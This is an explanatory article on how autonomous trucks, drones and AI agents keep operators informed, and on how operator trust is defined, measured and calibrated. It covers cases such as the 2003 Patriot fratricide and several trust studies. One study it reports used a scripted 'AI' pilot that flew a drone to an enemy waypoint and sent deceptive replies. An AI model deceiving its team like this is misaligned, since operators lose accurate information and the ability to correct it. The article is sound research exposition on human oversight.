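# How autonomous systems keep their operators informed: queries, situation reports and notice before action as supports for trust

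## Operators, autonomous systems and what trust means between them

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out some of its actions without a person dictating each one. Its operator is the person who supervises it during a task and can redirect or stop it. Uncrewed trucks, drones, automated cars and AI agents that use a computer on someone's behalf are all autonomous to some degree. Their operators have to decide when to step in, even though much of what these systems do happens out of sight or too fast to follow.

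An operator can find out what an autonomous system is doing by asking it, reading the reports it sends while it works, or receiving notice before it acts. Research on these exchanges belongs mostly to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of it concerns trust, particularly whether operators rely on a system when that reliance is warranted.

The line between an automated machine and an autonomous one is blurry. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), describes autonomy as a higher level of automation, in which the system adapts to unforeseen events instead of depending on external control. This distinction matters for the evidence on trust, much of which concerns older automation that follows fixed rules. In *Trusted Partners*, a report on military AI, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) thought it hard to predict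 how more capable systems would affect trust. People might over-trust complex machines even more, or they might avoid systems they cannot understand.

### Four trucks and a blocked road

The US Army wants to run supply convoys through combat zones with fewer soldiers aboard by mixing crewed and uncrewed trucks. In an article for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Konaev and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a convoy with one crewed truck leading uncrewed ones would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. But to trust the uncrewed trucks, soldiers need to know things like what a truck will do when it meets an obstacle. The article describes how engineers can address this by building in "what-if" queries and the ability to explain the truck's behaviour in terms the operator can easily follow.

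Suppose one operator supervises four uncrewed supply trucks, and rubble blocks the road in front of the third. The truck can wait, turn back, or take a track around the rubble. The operator cannot see the spot, has three other trucks to watch, and doesn't have the truck's sensor measurements of the track's width and slope. But the operator heard an hour ago that someone may have mined the track, and the truck doesn't have that information.

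That mutual dependence makes the operator and the trucks a human-machine team, meaning one or more people and autonomous systems whose work depends on each other and serves a common goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the report of an American expert committee, adds that each member has its own role and responsibilities. In the committee's judgement, calling an AI system a teammate does not make it humanlike or mean that people give up control. *TG of the Month*, a newsletter piece from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that some researchers prefer a comparison with dog handlers and their dogs, and that others would rather call the machine a tool. The choice of word makes little difference to the operator of the trucks, who would have the same worry about where a tool was going if it picked its own route.

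### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research on people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

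Vulnerability is central to this definition. Letting an empty truck find its own way through peaceful countryside takes hardly any trust, because little is at risk. The clause about monitoring also matters, because an operator who could watch every wheel turn and stop the truck in time would have little need of trust. Information about a machine therefore gives the operator grounds for trusting or distrusting it, and also reduces how much the operator has to take on trust.

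Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict the punishment, so nobody brings bad news. Likewise, a truck that stops at every obstacle, even where ambushes are common, is predictable, but a sensible operator would not send it to such places. Most messages from a machine make it more predictable, and it is easy to mistake that for a gain in trust.

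Trustworthiness is a property of the machine: how well it in fact does what people rely on it to do. For people, Mayer and colleagues break trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wishing the other person well) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). The last two fit a truck badly. The definition itself presupposes a party that others perceive as acting with a will of its own. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review by two engineers at the University of Iowa, therefore work with three other grounds for trust:

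- performance, or what the automation does, such as how often the truck has got past obstacles undamaged
- process, or how it works, such as the way its route planner weighs time against slope
- purpose, or why its designers built it, which might be to cope with bad roads but not with mines

A machine has no intentions in the human sense, on their account, but it embodies those of its designers. (An engineer who speaks of a truck's "intention" means only the action or plan its software has selected and not yet carried out.)

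Lee and See also define trust a little differently, as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish it from the intention to rely on a machine and, above all, from reliance, which is behaviour such as accepting what the system does, checking it, overriding it or switching it off. They do so because many things besides trust affect behaviour. An operator busy with the other three trucks may let the detour go ahead because they have no time to look into it. Another may trust the truck but still take over because they are confident in their own driving.

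Distinguishing trust from reliance seems to matter more than deciding whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. For supervisors, it is more practical to define trust as the operator's willingness to depend on the system where its failure could do harm. Under this definition, a record of who pressed which button is evidence about trust but not a direct measure of it. Questionnaires have their own difficulties.

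### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the system is. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse, while distrust, or undertrust, falls short of what it can do and leads to disuse. The literature has several near-synonyms for calibrated trust, and Mehrotra et al. (2024) list appropriate, warranted and justified trust among the keywords of their systematic review.

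An operator whose overall level of trust is about right can still make mistakes. Lee and See add two finer properties of trust. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so an operator who trusts an excellent truck barely more than a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. The trucks may follow a road very well but plan detours badly, or sense their surroundings well until dust covers a sensor. A single level of trust for "the trucks" can't reflect these differences, and at the blocked road the operator needs to know how far to trust the detour planner.

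The loss of a US Navy jet in Iraq shows the danger of overtrust. On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s returning from a mission over Baghdad approached an area with US Army batteries of Patriot, a highly automated missile defence system. According to Konaev and colleagues, the system misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile and issued a false alert. The tactical director at battalion command ordered the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready". Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, readying the launchers led it to fire within seconds, which destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

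Investigators attributed the accident in part to the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". That seems fair but incomplete. The order sounds like a preparation but in that mode amounted to permission to fire, so the crew also seem not to have understood what it would set off. The fault was not theirs alone. Patriot operators were fairly junior, their training gave them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile missiles, and the Army's air defence culture at the time encouraged too much trust in technology.

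Lee and See mention similar cases in aviation and shipping. In one, Airbus A320 pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground.

Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator study that supports this. When 25 pilots received an automated warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal, all of them shut the engine down. They also missed 55 percent of the automation's other failures, such as wrongly loaded altitude clearances, and more experienced pilots were less likely to catch them. The missed failures are perhaps stronger evidence of trust than the shutdowns, because ignoring a fire warning is so dangerous that a pilot might obey it without much trusting it.

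Undertrust causes less physical damage than overtrust. In a case that Lee and See cite, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) gives the example of drivers who keep hold of the wheel although the automation could drive more safely overall. Undertrust can also follow from high expectations. Konaev and colleagues report that people often expect a lot from intelligent machines and, after an error, may trust them less than they deserve, especially if the error comes early. An operator who saw one truck get stuck on the first morning might steer all four by hand for the rest of the week, and would then have less attention for each of them.

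So a message that raises trust is not necessarily a good one. If the third truck cannot manage the track, a confident, well-worded account of its detour does harm.

### What the operator knows

Situation awareness is the usual term for an operator's understanding of what is going on. Mica Endsley's definition, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. At the first level, the operator notices that the third truck has stopped. At the second, they understand that rubble is blocking its way and that the engine is fine. At the third, they foresee that the truck will turn onto the track in about a minute. The Patriot crew failed at the second level, mistaking an aircraft for a missile, and apparently at the third as well.

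Operators need to be aware of the machine as well as the terrain. The National Academies list an AI system's status, goals, confidence and projected actions among the things people need to track. They also cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance, but that count doesn't show how strong the link was.

Transparency is how far a system lets the operator see its state, its reasons and its expected next steps. It does not guarantee situation awareness, which is a property of the operator rather than the system. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, names attention and working memory as critical limits on how much people can take in and interpret. If four trucks each sent a full account of themselves every few seconds, they would be very transparent, but the operator might still miss the rubble.

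### How trust and information feed each other

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. When the third truck sends a message, for example, the operator updates their understanding of the truck and therefore how much they trust it. They then intervene or leave it alone. Either choice changes what the truck does next, and its next message reflects the change.

Trust and distrust can both be self-reinforcing. An operator who distrusts a system does not use it, so they learn little about what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. An operator who trusts a system highly may check on it less often and so come to trust it even more, despite occasional faults.

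When automation only points things out, say by highlighting possible targets on a screen, people can watch how well it does even while ignoring it. But they can observe how well automation carries out actions only while relying on it. An operator who takes the third truck's controls never finds out how it would have handled the track. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a machine's reliability improves.

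Communication partly solves this problem, since an operator can ask what the truck would have done instead of letting it try. But words can also set trust before there is any performance to judge by, whether or not they are accurate. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started out with high trust in its purpose.

### Three channels

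What distinguishes the three channels is who starts the exchange, and when.

- A query is a question the operator puts to the system about its state, reasons or intentions. The operator starts it, at any time. Seeing the third truck slow down, they might ask why, or ask what it would do if the track turned out to be flooded.
- A situation report is information the system sends unasked about its state, surroundings and progress. The system starts it, on a schedule or when something changes: the third truck has halted, with rubble across both lanes.
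- A notice before action states an intended action early enough for the operator to respond. The system starts it, after selecting the action and before carrying it out: the third truck will take the eastern track in forty seconds.

Queries, situation reports and notices can all cover the same subject. The answer to a query about the truck's plans may match a notice word for word, but the operator has to think to ask for it. A report that mentions a possible detour becomes a notice only when it states what the truck will do and leaves time to object. A message that arrives as the truck leaves the road is a situation report, even if it is worded as a notice. In the example, forty seconds is enough for the operator to pass on the rumour about mines, provided they are looking at the screen.

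Each channel places a different demand on the operator. With queries, the operator has to notice that information is missing and take the time to ask for it. The National Academies describe a study in which a software teammate worked with people to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate in a restricted form of natural language, but it did not anticipate what its human teammates needed to know. They had to request the information, which delayed their work on targets, and eventually coordination broke down across the whole team. More fluent software alone would not have fixed this, because the problem was that the software did not volunteer information. Situation reports remove the need to ask, but they take up the operator's attention, and four trucks take up four times as much. A notice before action interrupts the operator and may delay the truck while it waits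 for an answer.

The missile alert that the Patriot crew received was a situation report, and it was wrong. Konaev and colleagues do not mention any notice that readying the launchers would lead to a launch.

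## How trust is measured, and whether good communication can count as a measure of it

To find out whether queries, reports or notices change an operator's trust, researchers have to measure it. They can't observe trust directly, so they infer it from what operators say about themselves, what they do, or bodily signals such as heart rate. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, started from nearly 42,000 search results and ended up with thirty measures, more than half of them self-reports.

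They placed each measure within the model that Mayer and colleagues built around their definition of trust. Trust is one of six components in that model. An operator's opinion that a truck plans its detours well is part of perceived trustworthiness, and letting the truck take a detour is risk-taking behaviour. Trust, the willingness to let the truck take the detour, comes between the two. Many published trust scores actually measure perceived trustworthiness or risk-taking behaviour.

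### Questionnaires

The most cited trust scale is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Operators rate twelve statements. Some are about trust, such as whether the system is reliable and has integrity, and others are about distrust, such as whether it is deceptive or likely to cause harm. Researchers either reverse the distrust ratings and combine all twelve into one score, or report trust and distrust separately. The choice matters if, as some researchers think, a person can trust and distrust the same system at once.

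Gutzwiller and colleagues evaluated this checklist and found that positively or negatively slanted questions can also skew the results. *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* (Bhatti, 2021), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, cites their evaluation.

A newer scale, the Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST), has nine items covering how well the operator understands the system and how well the system performs. Kohn and colleagues classify it as a measure of perceived trustworthiness. The items on understanding look useful for studying communication, since clear messages should raise those ratings. But operators are rating their own understanding, and someone can feel sure they understand a truck's route planner and be wrong.

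Researchers most often measure trust with questions they write themselves, often just one. In a 1994 study of an automated plant, Lee and Moray asked, "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" A single question takes seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it throughout a task. But it reduces trust to one number, so it can't show that an operator trusts a truck's steering but not its choice of route.

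Some scales include communication in the trust score. In the *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale*, people rate statements such as "Team communication is reliable" alongside "The sensor data is dependable." That may be reasonable for a general picture of a team, but it is a problem when testing whether better messages increase trust, because part of the rise in the score will come from people rating the messages themselves.

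Writing better questions about trust is hard. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, thought that general questionnaires missed what trust means in battle, so they developed one for the US Army with advice from experienced soldiers. Some questions asked whether soldiers preferred the AI or a "battle buddy". The team collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top wargame to live firing. They ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, on the responses from three of the events. Three of the four resulting groups made sense: following the mission plan, danger, and comparison with a human soldier. The fourth contained positively worded questions about trust that counted negatively in the model. The team concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, and partly blamed confusing questions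 that asked two things at once.

Their questionnaire lacked construct validity, meaning that it didn't measure what it was supposed to measure. Evidently, a questionnaire can lack construct validity even when its questions sound as though they are about trust. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a framework for assessing trust measures, treats construct validity as the main criterion.

Even a valid questionnaire measures trust only at the moments when someone fills it in. Researchers usually give out the Jian checklist after a block of trials or at the end of a task. If an operator loses trust when a truck gets stuck and regains most of it over the next hour, the final score may show little of that change. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* notes that surveys cannot measure trust continuously, as a system would need to do to adapt to its operator's trust in real time. One partial solution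 is to have operators report during the task whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. This is quick, but it gives only relative changes.

Another option is to estimate trust between questionnaires. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise simulated robots that searched for survivors. The participants chose how far the robots should spread out, which traded speed against the chance of confirming a survivor's position. In its simplest form, the model updates trust at each step like this:

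T(next) = A × T(now) + B × P(now) + G × w

Here T is trust, P is the system's performance, and w stands for conditions that stay constant during the interaction. The researchers fit A, B and G to the data, and these values change when performance crosses a threshold, so that trust can fall quickly after poor performance and recover slowly after good performance. Williams and colleagues suggest that an interface could use such a model to monitor trust while asking the operator very little. But the equation has no separate term for messages, so two trucks with the same driving record would produce the same estimate even if only one explained its detours.

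### What operators do

Researchers can also watch whether operators accept a system's recommendations, check them, override them or hand over more of the work. This doesn't interrupt the operators, and it measures the behaviour that determines outcomes, such as whether a truck drives into a minefield.

Behaviour can also show how trust changes over time. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes how the European Space Agency tested an autonomous rover in Chile's Atacama Desert to prepare for a Mars mission. After the rover behaved as expected for several days, the operations team moved on to giving it high-level tasks and increasingly complex operations. This looks like growing trust, and the paper describes it that way, but it might also partly reflect the team getting better at using the rover.

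Reliance is difficult to use as a measure of trust because it also depends on workload and self-confidence. Lee and Moray therefore asked operators both how much they trusted the machine and how confident they were in doing the job themselves. On their account, people hand over a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves.

Checking is especially hard to interpret as a sign of distrust when communication is what is being studied. An operator who starts asking the third truck more questions may trust it less, or may have found that asking is easy. A designer who counts queries as a sign of distrust could conclude that a good query interface had damaged trust.

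### Why matching percentages can mislead

Comparing how often operators rely on a machine with how often it is right is not enough to show that their trust is calibrated, because the two rates can be close even when operators accept most of its wrong recommendations. Suppose a truck makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The operator accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. That makes 86 acceptances, so reliance is 86 percent, close to the truck's reliability of 80 percent.

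But the operator has accepted 70 percent of the errors. Counting both the right recommendations they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, they made 78 correct decisions. They would have made 80 by accepting everything without looking. Their checking was worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation costs more than about 1.3 times as much as rejecting a good one. (On a track that may be mined, it surely does.)

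A second operator could accept the same number of recommendations and do far better:

| | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 72 | 14 | 86 | 78 | 0.76 |
| Second operator | 79 | 7 | 86 | 92 | 2.63 |

The last column, d′ ("d prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. Chiou and Lee write in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that detection performance is usually the main outcome of interest when people supervise automation.

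In this model, each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. If the impressions of right and wrong recommendations form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. The operator accepts any recommendation that seems sounder than some cut-off.

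To calculate d′, take the share of right recommendations the operator accepted (0.90) and the share of wrong ones (0.70). Convert each into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, and subtract:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76

A d′ of zero would mean the operator accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rate and so could not tell them apart. The first operator, with a d′ of 0.76, can tell them apart a little.

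Telling this operator to be more careful would not help much. If they raised their cut-off until they accepted only half of the wrong recommendations, with d′ unchanged, they would also accept only about 62 of the 80 right ones. They would catch four more errors but reject ten more good recommendations. To accept fewer wrong recommendations and more right ones, they need to get better at telling them apart.

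Signal detection theory is perhaps the most useful way to think about what a machine's messages do. A message can move the cut-off by making the operator more or less trusting overall, or raise d′ by helping them see which detours are sound. Both could produce the same change on a questionnaire. In Lee and See's terms, d′ is closest to the specificity of trust, since it reflects whether the operator trusts the truck at the right moments.

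The measure works only if someone knows which recommendations were right. That is easy in a simulator but often impossible in the field, where nobody sees how a rejected recommendation would have turned out. The measure also requires many wrong recommendations. With only 20, the operator's true rate of accepting them could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. A machine that is right 99 times out of 100 would need to make 2,000 recommendations to produce 20 wrong ones.

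### Signals from the body

An operator's skin conductance, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity can vary during work, and researchers can record them without asking questions. This makes them attractive for tracking trust from moment to moment.

Physiological measures of trust are hard to interpret. Kohn and colleagues link skin conductance and heart rate to perceived risk as well as trust. An operator's pulse may rise as the third truck turns onto the track because they doubt its planner, or because they trust the planner but have heard about the mines. Eye movements are also ambiguous, since people watch both things they distrust and things that matter.

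Brain measurements might eventually overcome the limits of people's insight into their own trust. Kohn and colleagues found neural evidence for some judgements behind trust, such as those about reputation and moral character, but researchers had made little use of such evidence to study trust in automation. For now, bodily signals seem most useful for showing that something has changed, so that a researcher can look for the reason.

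### What anticipatory pushing shows

Communication is another kind of behaviour, and a group at Arizona State University examined whether it could serve as a live measure of trust. They looked at anticipatory pushing, which means sending a teammate information they will need before they ask for it. In the thesis's example, a navigator tells a pilot the next waypoint and its altitude restriction.

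Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who communicated by text chat. Participants played the navigator and photographer and believed that the pilot was an AI. The pilot was actually an experimenter following a script with a limited vocabulary, which allowed the researchers to introduce the same failures for every team.

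The first of the five missions was routine, and the other four included failures. Displays stopped showing flight information, messages between the photographer and the pilot got through in only one direction, or the "AI" stopped responding properly. In one failure, the "AI" flew the drone to an enemy waypoint and sent deceptive replies. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire, with nine items about each teammate, after the first and fifth missions. The researchers counted anticipatory pushes in the chat logs.

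Bhatti and colleagues write in their abstract that, under degraded conditions, pushing and trust both rose between the humans and both fell between the humans and the AI. In their results, trust in the AI did fall, but pushing towards it didn't. The navigator sent significantly more unprompted information to the AI pilot in the degraded missions, and that pair had the most pushing of all. The photographer's pushing to the pilot showed no statistically significant change (p = 0.060). Pushing between the two humans rose, and according to the discussion their trust in each other tended to rise too, although the results section reports the reverse for the navigator's trust in the photographer.

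So people gave the AI more information even though they trusted it less. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that the failing pilot needed more direction and that often only the navigator could provide it. The humans may also have been trying to control the pilot, treating it more as automation than as a teammate. If so, the amount of information people send to a machine is a better guide to how much help they think it needs than to how much they trust it.

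The fall in the trust questionnaire score was probably also a step towards calibration, because a pilot that flies to an enemy waypoint and lies about it deserves less trust than before.

In a thesis using data from 28 of these teams, Bhatti tested whether the person who receives pushed information comes to trust the sender. The correlation between the navigator's pushes and the photographer's trust was −0.018 in the routine mission and 0.056 in the degraded ones. The correlation between the photographer's pushes and the navigator's trust was 0.165 in the degraded missions. None was statistically significant, and even the largest would account for less than 3 percent of the variation in trust.

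A stepwise regression that considered the pairs and conditions together did find a link between the navigator's pushing and the photographer's trust. In the degraded missions, trust rose with pushing up to a point, then levelled off or declined. The whole model accounted for 10.9 percent of the variation. Bhatti takes this as support for a positive link between pushing and trust among the humans, but cautions that it does not show which causes which.

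This is weak support. Stepwise methods select the predictors that happen to fit, and this analysis seems to have treated each person's two questionnaires as if they came from different people, so its p-values are probably too low. The routine mission always came first, so practice could explain some of the increase in pushing. The study also combined teams with three kinds of training. A third of the teams had learned to send each other information promptly, and another third had learned not to overtrust the AI, so the training targeted both things the analysis tried to relate. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real-world automation system, also cautions that laboratory studies with novices may miss aspects of trust that take longer to develop.

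The evidence on machine communication has a bigger gap, because the AI pilot was designed never to push information to its teammates. The experiment therefore cannot show whether operators come to trust a machine that volunteers what they need. Bhatti cites earlier work by Demir and colleagues in which human teammates stopped pushing information when a synthetic teammate stopped. This makes pushing information even harder to use as a measure of trust, because people may be copying the machine's behavior.

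### Whether communication can stand in for trust

A more ambitious proposal is to measure trust through the quality of the machine's own communication. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust should follow trustworthiness.
2. Operators judge trustworthiness by what they can learn about the machine.
3. So the ease of querying a machine, the steadiness of its reports and the notice it gives before acting are measures of trust.

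Using good communication as a measure of trust has practical appeal because engineers don't need to know what operators are thinking. They can measure how much effort a query takes, how much attention the reports use up and how quickly operators respond after a notice.

The ideal of calibrated trust is that trust should follow trustworthiness, and few people in the field would reject it. It assumes that someone can establish how trustworthy the machine is. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, points out that researchers only sometimes treat trustworthiness as objectively measurable and have no agreed definition of trust. A more important limit is that the ideal describes what trust ought to be, and actual trust often departs from it.

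Operators judge a system only partly by what they can learn about it. They also bring a general tendency to trust machines, which affects them before they have any experience of the system. Kohn and colleagues say that its influence fades as experience accumulates. The system's reputation also matters. Operators may not look up all the information available to them, even when a detail such as the track's width is one click away.

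Even if both premises were entirely true, the conclusion would not follow, because the communication score measures the interface and trust is a state of the operator. Two trucks with identical interfaces would get the same score even if one had an excellent detour planner and the other a poor one, although an operator should trust them differently. Two operators supervising the same truck would also differ in their trust if one had watched a similar truck roll over the day before, but the truck's score would be the same.

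One could try to close this gap by redefining trust. Bhatti and colleagues propose that trust in a teammate is the expectation that teammates will share needed information in a way that helps the team reach its goals safely. This definition makes communication central, and it fits a drone crew whose members each hold different information. But it is too narrow for a supervisor, because a truck could share everything the operator needs and still drive into a ditch.

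The more worrying objection is that good messages can increase trust in a bad system, such as the truck with the poor planner. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a US Army report (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019), describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues. In its account, people who got explanations for an automated aid's errors trusted it more appropriately, while some who got none distrusted even a reliable aid. Explanations helped there because the aid was worth relying on despite its errors. The same kind of explanation could also lead people to excuse an aid that makes too many mistakes.

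Chiou and Lee are sympathetic to evaluating how a machine interacts with people, but they don't think supplying information is enough. They are developing a way to rate a machine's "responsivity", meaning its ability to anticipate what is useful and respond accordingly in varied situations. Their five preliminary criteria include whether the machine detects that a person has missed a relevant signal and whether it communicates its limitations in time. A responsive truck would detect that the operator had not looked at its notice about the track, and respond. Chiou and Lee describe the planned tool as a measure of the machine's trustworthiness and the team's effectiveness, which seems right, though they had yet to test it with human participants.

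### Testing what the operator expects

The best reply to these objections is the narrower claim that easy queries, steady reports and timely notice can serve as measures of the conditions for calibrated trust. They show whether an operator has had a fair chance to find out what the machine is doing. Learning whether the operator has used that chance requires testing what they now expect the machine to do.

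In one possible test, operators see a series of obstacles, only some of which the truck can handle, and predict what the truck will do at each one and whether it will succeed. The second prediction is essential because an operator may correctly foresee that the truck will take the eastern track without realising that the track is too narrow for it. That operator would find the truck predictable and still trust it too much. Researchers can score the predictions of success with d′, as in the example above, and compare operators who received the truck's messages with others who had the same experience of the truck but no messages.

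The comparison would distinguish persuasion from understanding. If the messages make operators more willing to accept detours but no better at predicting which ones will fail, the messages have only lowered the threshold for accepting one. If predictions improve but operators still accept bad detours, the cause is probably something else, such as workload or low confidence in their own driving.

Letting trucks fail in a test is expensive, and in space such tests are often ruled out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a safer arrangement, in which the system chooses an action but doesn't carry it out, so that operators can check the decision first. Engineers introduced AEGIS, software that plans the collection of science data, in this way, letting it carry out more of the planning steps over time before allowing it to act. The same arrangement would let operators commit to a prediction before they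 see the machine's choice. It can't fully show whether the choice would have worked, so researchers would still need simulation to test that.

### Trust Readiness Levels

Hobbs and colleagues offer the clearest attempt to build operator understanding into a formal assessment. They worked on behalf of a partnership between the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. NASA has long graded the maturity of technologies on a scale from 1 to 9. The new scheme grades autonomous space systems on two such scales, one for the technology and one for trust. These are the nine Trust Readiness Levels:

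| Level | What the system has to achieve |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its conceptual performance is acceptable to the designer |
| 2 | Its task performance is understandable (traceable and logical) to the designer |
| 3 | Its task performance is acceptable and understandable to a tester |
| 4 | The same, across several task conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | Its performance is acceptable and understandable to an operator in a simulated environment |
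| 6 | The same, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | The same, in an operational environment |
| 8 | The same, across several task conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators accepts and understands its performance across such conditions |

This scheme suits calibration in two ways. It requires operators to see the system in conditions where it is likely to go wrong, so a machine can't reach the top level on easy demonstrations. The third truck might reach level 7 in a real convoy on good roads and get no further until operators had seen it with dust on its sensors. The scheme also rates trust separately from technical readiness, which makes mismatches between the two visible. Hobbs and colleagues treat high trust in an immature system as over-confidence and low trust in a mature one as under-confidence.

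The weak point is the word "understandable". None of the nine levels specifies how to check that an operator has understood anything, so an assessor could simply ask the operator. The technical scale is slightly more specific, since its eighth level requires tests to confirm that operations teams understand the system's behaviour well enough to direct it, but it doesn't specify what those tests should involve. Hobbs and colleagues expect the trust criteria to need more research.

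Rewarding acceptance is risky without such a check. The Patriot crews of 2003 might well have called their system both acceptable and understandable. A stricter version of level 8 would have operators predict before each trial whether the system would fail.

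## Asking the machine what it intends

An operator who has to predict whether a truck will get past an obstacle can start by asking the truck. Some questions are much harder for its software to answer than others. The software can report the truck's speed from one sensor reading, but to work out what the truck would do if the track were under water, it has to run its decision-making on a situation that hasn't happened.

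### Five kinds of question

Operators' questions about what a machine is doing mostly fall into five kinds, and the system needs something different for each:

| Question | Put to the third truck | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Have you stopped? | Current sensor readings and a log of its actions |
| Why? | Why are you leaving the road? | A record of its goal and of the conditions that led to the choice |
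| Why not something else? | Why not wait for someone to clear the rubble? | The same record for the options it rejected, or a way to plan with the alternative |
| What will you do next? | Where will you rejoin the road? | The rest of its plan, or a forecast if it chooses one step at a time |
| What would you do if…? | What if the track is under water? | A model of the world that it can alter, and a way to make decisions within it |

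In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 participants would want to ask household robots. The participants watched short videos of robots cooking, cleaning and tidying, and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The largest of the 12 categories was details of the task, such as which ingredients went into a salad, with 21.4 percent of the questions. Why-questions made up 9.8 percent and questions about future actions 4.3 percent. Only 77 questions, about 4 percent, were about what the robot would do if something went wrong or circumstances changed.

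Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each of their questions. The category that includes what-if questions had the highest average rating, 4.01 out of 5, while why-questions came second to last with 3.58. A robot designed to answer only the most common questions would therefore miss some that people care about most. The gap is modest, though, and participants were imagining a robot at home after watching it for about half a minute, so someone supervising four trucks might have other priorities.

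Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, found a very different mix of questions. They showed 15 people computer-generated plans for three scenarios, and 157 of the 168 questions they asked were why-questions. The researchers had expected this because they were testing what people ask when they already know the planner's model of the world well. The household data also suggest that people ask about what they can't already see. Details of the task accounted for 36 percent of the questions about written reports but only 16 percent of those about videos, where viewers could see the details for themselves.

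Krarup and colleagues classify about 90 percent of their questions as contrastive, that is, as questions about why the system did one thing rather than another. That figure depends on a broad definition of "contrastive". The largest group, with 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", which many people would call a plain why-question. In the household study, only 28 percent of why-questions named an alternative.

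A why-question often implies an alternative without stating it, and a system that guesses the wrong alternative gives a useless answer. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. That explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. An operator who asks why the truck is taking the eastern track might mean "rather than waiting" or "rather than the western track".

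### Reading a stored goal and plan

The most direct way to answer a why-question is to look up the reason. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents allow this because they keep explicit records of facts about their surroundings (beliefs), their goals (desires) and the plans they have adopted (intentions). The names come from theories of human action, but here they refer to data structures.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, represents such an agent's options as a goal-plan tree. The main goal is at the top and individual actions are at the bottom. At some points in between, the agent has to complete every branch, and at others it chooses one. Branches can have conditions, such as having money for a shop. To explain an action, the software finds it in the tree and works upwards, collecting three kinds of reason:

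- the goals that the action served
- the conditions that made it possible, or that ruled out other options
- the agent's preferences, where more than one option was open

Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts. The agent had the goal of getting kitchen coffee. It had its own card, and a staff card was available, which the kitchen option requires. Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office. The agent ranks using its own card above borrowing one, and kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop.

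Suppose someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's. The software finds the lowest point in the tree where the branches leading to the two actions meet, and drops the reasons that apply equally to both. Here it drops Ann's absence, which has no bearing on whose card to use. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and that it ranks using that card above borrowing one. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter these contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once full explanations had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same however long the full ones got.

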